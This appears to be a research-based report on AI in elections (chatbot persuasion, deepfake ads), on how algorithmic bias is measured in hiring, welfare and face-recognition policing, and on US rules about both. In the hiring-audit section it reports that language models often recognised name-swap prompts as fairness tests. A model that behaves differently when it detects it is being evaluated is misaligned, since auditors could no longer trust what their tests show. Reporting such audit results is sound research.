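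A persuasive chatbot can also talk people out of a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

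Before this study, many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs and that facts would not change believers' minds. One likely reason for the result is that the model could answer the specific evidence each person gave, which few friends or relatives know enough to do.

Ordinary chatbots also seem to resist well-known falsehoods without special instructions. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, ran on popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed common claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud.

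Chatbots can spread false beliefs or correct them, depending on who instructs them and on what subject. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect is larger overall. Chatbots might correct more false beliefs than they spread about famous conspiracy theories, on which much accurate text exists, and do the reverse for very recent news. The balance might also differ for the few people whose private false beliefs grow over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that agrees with them. A rule that made chatbots refuse all political questions would prevent some errors, but also the corrections.

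### Fakes in real elections

Many people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials and technology companies prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that never came. The best-known American fake that year was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters in New Hampshire's primary to wait until November to vote. According to the magazine, the call had limited impact.

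In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a December 2024 essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have made most of the deceptive half cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or an editor.

By 2026 the fakes were better and campaigns were much less reluctant to use them. Republicans told Axios that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, had found 33 such advertisements by May. Its September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), counted at least 164, on which campaigns had spent just under $80 million. Xinhua reports that by October the count had reached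 220 and spending was more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle.

These are counts of advertisements that used AI, and many were not deceptive. One, for example, was a video-game parody of a Senate candidate, which viewers are unlikely to have mistaken for news footage. The counts are also certainly too low, because the researchers look for news reports, disclaimers and suspicious visuals, and so catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtle ones. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, say that many of the ads carry no disclosure because state laws vary.

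Some advertisements showed lifelike images of real people saying or doing things they had not said or done. Xinhua describes one in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughs at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Citizens for Sanity released six AI advertisements mocking the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico. PolitiFact quotes one in which the fake Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

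Talarico replied with his own advertisements, one of which carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that Democrats generally avoided the technology and used it as an argument against Republicans.

Talarico won. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had failed to move voters, and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Similarly, days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of first-preference votes.

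These results make it hard to believe that deepfakes can reliably defeat a candidate, though Talarico might have won by more without them. Republicans lost heavily across the country in 2026 and were also the main users of AI advertisements, so a simple comparison of candidates who used AI with those who didn't would mostly reflect the national swing against Republicans.

Experiments with fakes are less reassuring than the election results. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes moved opinion as much as real recordings did, and people rated them at least as credible. That contradicts the political operatives who told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real. But real recordings of politicians don't usually change many minds, so deepfakes that match them may not either. *Human-Made Ads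 Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers tended to prefer advertisements made by people over AI ones, although an advertisement can work on someone who dislikes it.

Foreign governments use the technology too. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Readers who suspect a fake can't rely on a chatbot to check it. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

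### Why elections look calmer than experiments

There are good reasons why a chatbot might have no visible effect on an election even if it can move an opponent by 10 points in nine minutes.

People in an experiment pay attention because a researcher has asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, and that they averaged seven, so many evidently found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a paid survey, whereas a voter at home can close the window. The people whom the chatbots moved most, those who were initially opposed, are also the least likely to start talking to the other side's chatbot. Friends, newspapers and the rival campaign may also undo the effect on a voter.

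Suppose, with invented figures, that an election has a million voters and a campaign gets 2% of them, or 20,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. If 3% of those people change their vote, the campaign gains 600 votes. If a third of the effect survives until election day a month later, it keeps 200. Each of those votes came from the opponent, so the margin moves by 400 votes, or 0.04% of the total. That could decide a very close race, but a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would not detect it. A deepfake's effect would be just as hard to detect if it were the same size. A small effect may therefore exist even when observers see none.

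Kapoor and Narayanan stress a further limit on the effect of fakes, which is that false content spreads largely because people want it. Someone who shares a fake picture of Talarico defacing a Bible probably disliked him already, and enjoys the picture without changing their opinion. Such people have always had plenty of material, since putting a misleading caption on a genuine photograph costs nothing. If AI fakes mostly replace older kinds of falsehood, $137 million worth of them could leave voters about as misinformed as before.

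Better measurement would resolve only some of the uncertainty. Researchers could offer a chatbot to randomly chosen voters during a real campaign and see how many used it and how they voted. They could hardly do the same with a deepfake, because they would have to deceive the public in a real election. The effect of fakes on elections will therefore probably stay uncertain, however much data the platforms release.

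These arguments explain the past better than they predict the future. The limit on reach is the most likely to stop applying. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that gave its own chatbot a political slant would already have an audience. The midterm results don't cover that case, because Wesleyan counted advertisements rather than conversations.

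### The best-proved route

The persuasion experiments are the strongest evidence of cause and effect. They were randomised, so they establish general causation, at least under survey conditions. But they show only that chatbots can persuade people when someone tells them to, and most of the chatbots' claims were true.

The best evidence that false content from AI products in ordinary use already causes harm comes from chatbots' wrong answers. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions again and check the replies against the news, and a tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for one wrong answer. The typical loss from a wrong answer may be small. Deceptive content clearly wrongs the people it depicts, even if it changes no votes, but the evidence that it has changed an election is weak.

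A rule on wrong answers would also be the easiest to write. The EBU wants AI companies to publish their error rates regularly, by language and market. That would cost little and replace the ageing 2025 figures. A law against false political content would have to be justified by electoral effects that nobody has managed to measure.

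## Algorithmic bias: how it arises and how it is measured

Anyone with the records of an employer or welfare office can count how often its software wrongly rejects or suspects people from different groups. That makes bias easier to measure than a deepfake's effect on an election. But several measures of bias are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program.

### Where bias enters

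Software that ranks people usually predicts something about them. What its makers care about is often hard to measure, so they choose something easier to predict. Brauner and Chan give the example of an algorithm that predicted spending instead of medical need, and so underestimated Black patients' needs. The example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the finding that a better measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

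The algorithm may well have predicted costs accurately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that it would therefore have passed a conventional validity check. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

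Bias can also come from unrepresentative data. A face recognition program scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. If its developers trained it on few faces from some group, it may score two strangers from that group too high and report a false match. *FRTE Demographics*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these programs, explains that such false matches occur even when the photographs are excellent. Bad photographs more often make the program miss true matches, as when a camera underexposes dark skin.

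Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't prevent bias, because other facts can act as proxies for them. Amsterdam built a model to detect faulty welfare applications from 15 facts about each applicant, none of them a legally protected characteristic. It still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. A proxy can be hard to recognise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury to predict strokes. These mostly identify people who see doctors often, so the model could underestimate the stroke risk of people who don't.

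Language models can find proxies for demographic identity in ordinary prose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another in which résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers had removed the identifying details.

Past decisions can also bias a model. In an invented example, 5% of welfare claimants in both Northside and Southside claim too much. The city investigates 2,000 of Northside's 10,000 claimants and 1,000 of Southside's 10,000, so it finds 100 cases in Northside and 50 in Southside. A model trained on data that labels all other claimants as honest will rate Northside claimants twice as risky. If the city then sends more investigators to Northside, they will find more cases there, and next year's data will seem to confirm the rating.

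Finally, staff may follow a skewed recommendation. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Some participants saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, that the researchers had skewed towards one race. People who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely skewed, people followed them about 90% of the time. The participants weren't filling real jobs, and a real recruiter might take more care if they have to work with the new employee, or less if they have 300 applications to read. Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weak safeguard unless that person has the time and information to disagree.

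### Three measures of fairness

Selection-rate parity means that a program selects the same share of each group. Equal error rates means that its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people it flags among those it shouldn't flag, and the false negative rate is the share it misses among those it should flag. Calibration means that a given score implies the same probability in every group. For a yes-or-no flag, this means that the same share of flags are correct in each group, which statisticians call predictive parity.

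US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths test. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. For example, suppose a screening program selects 120 of 300 men and 42 of 150 women. The rates are 40% and 28%, and 28/40 is 0.70, so the program fails the test. It would pass if it selected six more of the women, since 48 of 150 is 32%, exactly four-fifths of 40%.

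The test is easy to use but crude. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, though one more interview would have made the rates equal. In a very large sample, a small but definite gap can pass, since a gap of three percentage points fails only when the favoured group's rate is below 15%. The result also depends on which outcome one counts. In the example above, the program rejects 60% of men and 72% of women, and 60/72 is 0.83, which would pass. The test also ignores qualifications, so a failure is normally a reason to investigate further and doesn't settle whether the employer discriminated.

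### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a program flags people who are likely to commit another crime. Four quantities describe how it does in any one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

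They always obey this equation:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is because the program correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group and, for each person correctly flagged, wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who won't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

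Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates. In both, the program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, so its flags are equally reliable and it catches the same share of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

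A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The makers could equalise the false positive rates by raising the rate to 20% in the group with the lower base rate, but the program would then wrongly flag 160 people there, and half its flags would be wrong. They could instead lower the rate to 5% in the other group and keep its flags equally reliable, but the program would then correctly flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders there. This trade-off disappears only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

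This was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally accurate for both races.

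*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that both sides could be right. The 2017 version gives the equation above and the base rates in ProPublica's data, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPVs and FNRs, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearer two, because COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

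The equation doesn't show which measure a court should care about. If flags were less reliable for one race, a judge would have to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, which seems wrong too. But a defendant who would never have reoffended doesn't benefit from the reliability of other people's flags. As Chouldechova points out, the harm depends on how courts use the score and is greatest when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score brought only an offer of drug treatment or help finding a job, unequal false positive rates would matter much less.

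The base rates are also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because ProPublica's data recorded whether police charged people with new crimes, and police miss many crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference comes from policing, and the scores could be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes.

This mathematics applies only to predictions about groups whose base rates differ, so a company can't use it to excuse every disparity. When a program treats two otherwise identical job applications differently because of the applicants' names, no difference in base rates is involved.

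### Hiring

Economists have long tested employers by sending out fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. In one from 2004, applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. The callback rate for Black names was therefore 0.67 times the rate for white names, which would fail the four-fifths test. In the other, from 2022, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names.

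Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They created four pairs of matching candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings, then told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to each candidate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the pairs. In the other 1,396, it said yes to only the candidate with the white name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

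Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women, by up to 5.80 points.

The paper suggests that changes in the later stages of training pushed models from copying the prejudices in their training text to overcorrecting for them, and then towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and its evidence about the earlier period comes from a single model. As the paper notes, a preference for Black or female applicants is also unequal treatment.

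Other audits have produced different results. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues found that models scored women above equally qualified men but scored Black men lower. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists studies in which models gave the least favourable advice about Black women, preferred white applicants to Hispanic ones, or preferred applicants with white women's names to all others.

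These studies used different models, résumés and questions, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question was responsible. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the name. The models rated some applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused others, and ranked others in groups of four.

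The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups. With that many, chance alone would make about two look significant at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. Being listed first in a ranking helped a candidate at least as much as any racial difference the researchers found. This advantage is also unfair, but it doesn't harm one race more than another if employers shuffle the list.

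They also tested whether their method could have missed disparities by planting artificial ones in the data. The method reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. With extra data, they could rule out even a small penalty in the hiring rankings, but not in lending or emergency care.

When the five models were shown one application under four names, they described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without any hint, and they always ranked the candidates equal. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so recognising a fairness test may not explain the equal rankings. When the researchers varied the applications enough to hide the purpose, the models described the request as a fairness test without a hint only 2% of the time, which makes those results more informative.

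A name-swap audit is a randomised experiment. Since only the name changes, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. For the model and instructions tested, the audit proves cause and effect more firmly than any study of real applicants could. But an employer will use other instructions, and perhaps other software that turns the model's answers into a shortlist. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model that passes in one format may fail in another.

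The method also can't detect some kinds of bias. Suppose a program marks down anyone who has taken two years off work. It would pass the audit if it treated Emily and Greg alike when both had worked without a break. But it would still reject more women, because women more often take time off to look after children. Finding this kind of disparate impact requires data on real applicants. Names are also a weak signal of race, and dialect might affect a model's output even when a name doesn't.

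An average can also hide a problem. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed much the same whatever the applicant's name, but the praise and criticism varied with it, mostly in a small number of extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions, which might not show up in an audit that compares averages. The average gap can be zero even when a name affects individual decisions, because it may help an applicant in one application and hurt them in the next.

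The audits give good evidence that some language models have treated applicants differently because of their names, and fairly good evidence that the effect is small or reversed in many recent models. They don't measure how many applicants have missed out on jobs as a result, and only employers and their suppliers have the records needed to find out.

### Welfare

The best-documented failures of algorithms in welfare are in the Netherlands. An algorithm played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because officials also demanded large repayments for small mistakes, so a wrong suspicion could ruin a family.

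Rotterdam used an algorithm to rank welfare recipients, partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Amsterdam tried much harder. Its model, called Smart Check, gave each new welfare application a risk score, and staff would investigate applications that scored above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of the cases it did investigate. It also gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on real applicants' data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

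| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the top three rows, but against Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates. The figures in the table imply that the city's staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Some of that difference may reflect prejudice.

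The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. To reduce the gap, the city gave more weight in training to past cases in which staff had judged a Western applicant worth investigating or had cleared a non-Western applicant, and less weight to the opposite cases.

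In tests, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, much as the equation predicts, and unintentionally made the model less fair to full-time parents.

Then the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

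The extra investigations arose because the model was trained on data with a far higher share of problem cases than staff normally found. Staff had judged more than half of the applications in the training data worth investigating, but in normal work they flagged only about 7%. The city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or a three-month sample may have been too small to give a stable result.

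Some caution about the figures is sensible because the journalists never saw individual records and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. But Amsterdam's experience is still a strong warning about relying on tests before release. The city chose a measure, published its methods, corrected the model and checked the correction, yet the results from three months of real use still differed from those in testing.

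### Policing

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can use face recognition software to search a database for similar faces. Even if the suspect is not in the database, the software can return innocent people who look similar, and larger databases contain more of them. In one of its tests, NIST sets each program to wrongly match about 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers overall. At that rate, a search through a million such strangers would produce about 30 false matches. Police can use a stricter setting, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for.

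Face recognition programs produce false matches more often for some demographic groups than for others. In 2019 NIST found that demographic differences in these false positives were much larger than those in false negatives, and that they affected many but not all programs. The most accurate programs made far fewer errors of any kind. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persisted in the September 2026 results.

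Britain has published unusually detailed figures for a system in daily use. Police there run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes a test of the software by the National Physical Laboratory. If the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches. The laboratory also measured how often the software returned someone when the right person was not there. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates:

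| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 1,000 such searches for Black women, the software would return innocent people about 99 times, while in 1,000 searches for white people it would usually return none. But a press report in the AI Incident Database says the analysts measured these rates at a lower setting of the tool, and the Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

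Police chiefs briefly reduced the disparity by using a stricter threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, which one would need to know to judge the decision.

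An earlier British test of a different program, used on live camera images, found the same pattern. According to ID Tech, Black people were significantly more likely to be falsely matched at loose settings, but false matches disappeared at the strictest setting. An accuracy test is therefore little guide to bias in practice unless police disclose the setting they use. The Home Office has bought a replacement for its database software and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic differences.

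The Home Office also relies on trained staff to check every match and look for other evidence. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, and that some searches had used blurred photographs (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS*, 2026).

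Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, is a grandmother in Oklahoma who spent six months in jail. A search had linked her face to that of a woman who stole money from banks in Maryland, a state Williams had never visited. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike, and didn't check where Williams had been.

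The software can also corrupt the evidence meant to confirm its match. Police may put the person it found in a photo line-up with five other people and ask a witness to choose. The witness is likely to choose that person, because the software selected them for looking like the suspect and the others were not chosen that way. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to this. Some officers also ignored obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted.

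The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine such arrests by March 2026, while Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* puts the total at 15. The true number is unknown and probably higher, since people may never learn that police used the software. Most of the known victims are Black. Higher false match rates could explain this, but so could the racial make-up of police databases or officers' readiness to believe a match. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

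The cases do show specific causation unusually well. Without the false match, police would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Oklahoma. They would also have had little reason to arrest her if they had checked her alibi, so the officers were partly to blame. A rule that covered only the software's accuracy would not address their failure to check. Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

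### Compared with what?

People discriminate too, so a biased program may still be an improvement on the staff it replaces, which is a good objection to banning a program merely because it is biased. In the résumé experiments, large employers favoured white applicants by an average of 1.6 points, while several recent language models had no detectable racial gap. An employer who replaced a prejudiced recruiter with one of those models might well treat applicants more fairly.

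Amsterdam's original model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the city's staff. The staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones. The model therefore introduced a bias against non-Dutch applicants that the office hadn't had.

In policing, it is often unclear what face recognition replaces. Witnesses make mistakes without it, and a good match might clear someone a witness wrongly picked out. But before the software, Maryland detectives had no practical way to compare a thief's picture with the face of a stranger in Oklahoma. A fair comparison would count both the crimes police solve and the innocent people they arrest because of such searches, but US police don't publish the figures needed for this.

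The same average bias can also do more damage when one program makes many of the decisions. Suppose each of ten employers has a 50% chance of unfairly rejecting a certain applicant. If they decide independently, all ten will reject her about once in a thousand times. If they all use the same program and it always gives her the same answer, all ten will reject her half the time. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, but in the second she may be unable to find work. But a single program is easier to correct than ten recruiters. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could fix much of the hospital algorithm's bias by changing what it predicted.

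Whether a program is better than the staff it replaces depends on the office, and an office can find out only if it keeps using both for a while. Amsterdam let the model replace the staff's screening completely during its pilot, so it could not compare them under the same conditions. It could have sent a random share of applications to staff instead. To have a good chance of distinguishing a method that wrongly flags 10% of applicants from one that wrongly flags 13%, a city would need about 1,800 applications for each method, and more to compare how each treats different groups.

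## How rules on bias and false content have fared

Researchers can measure bias better than most other AI harms. Yet by December 2026, lawmakers had delayed or weakened the most ambitious rules against bias, and employers had largely ignored one of the oldest. US judges had blocked several laws against election deepfakes. Rules against fake sexual images had fared better, though not everywhere.

### New York's hiring audits

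In 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, the first US law to require bias audits of hiring software. Employers were increasingly using such software to screen applicants, and researchers had warned that it could repeat past discrimination. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool has had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the same ratios as the four-fifths test.

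However, the law sets no failing result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, but it has also given rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish them.

Employers can also avoid the law easily, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or has no tool that falls under it, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

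According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city department responsible for enforcement had received two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because few applicants know that software screened them.

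### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but complained of its "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026) and set up a group to revise it.

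The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the state attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. In May, the legislature replaced the law before it had taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

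The federal government had sided with xAI. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting programs designed to increase diversity. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, the department argued that making a hiring program more favourable to one group necessarily makes it less favourable to another.

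This argument is strong against some corrections, such as Amsterdam's, which weighted past cases differently depending on the applicant's nationality. It is weaker against corrections like the one to the hospital algorithm, which was made fairer by predicting patients' illness instead of their past spending, without treating any patient differently because of race. Colorado replaced its law before any judge decided the question.

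The new law keeps most of the duties towards individuals and drops the broader ones:

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Assess each system's impact | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that a program is helping to decide | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes |
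| Let people correct their data and ask for human review | Yes | Yes |

Colorado's legislature dropped the duties most likely to reveal bias. From 1 January 2027, a rejected borrower will be able to correct a wrong income figure and ask for a person to review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the program and may not simply defer to it, which is an improvement on a cursory approval. But the law doesn't require lenders to compare rejections across groups. A separate Colorado privacy law requires some companies to disclose whether they have evaluated such systems for bias.

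Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the release of the final rules and the start of the first duties. The request for more time is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only shortly before companies have to follow them.

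### Building on discrimination law

Illinois took a simpler approach and amended its Human Rights Act. According to AI Law Tracker, the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. People can complain as they would about any other discrimination at work.

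California's civil rights regulator took a similar step in October 2025, with rules that confirm the state's discrimination law covers automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. If an applicant sues, the employer can cite its bias testing as a defence, and the applicant can cite a lack of testing. This gives employers an incentive to test, which New York's law doesn't provide.

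A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, begins on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people before using an automated system for an important decision, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person. But the rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules don't apply if a reviewer understands the program's output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A company could formally meet this test even if its reviewers agree with the program nearly every time. The rules also don't cover many small companies, whereas Colorado's law has no exemption based on size.

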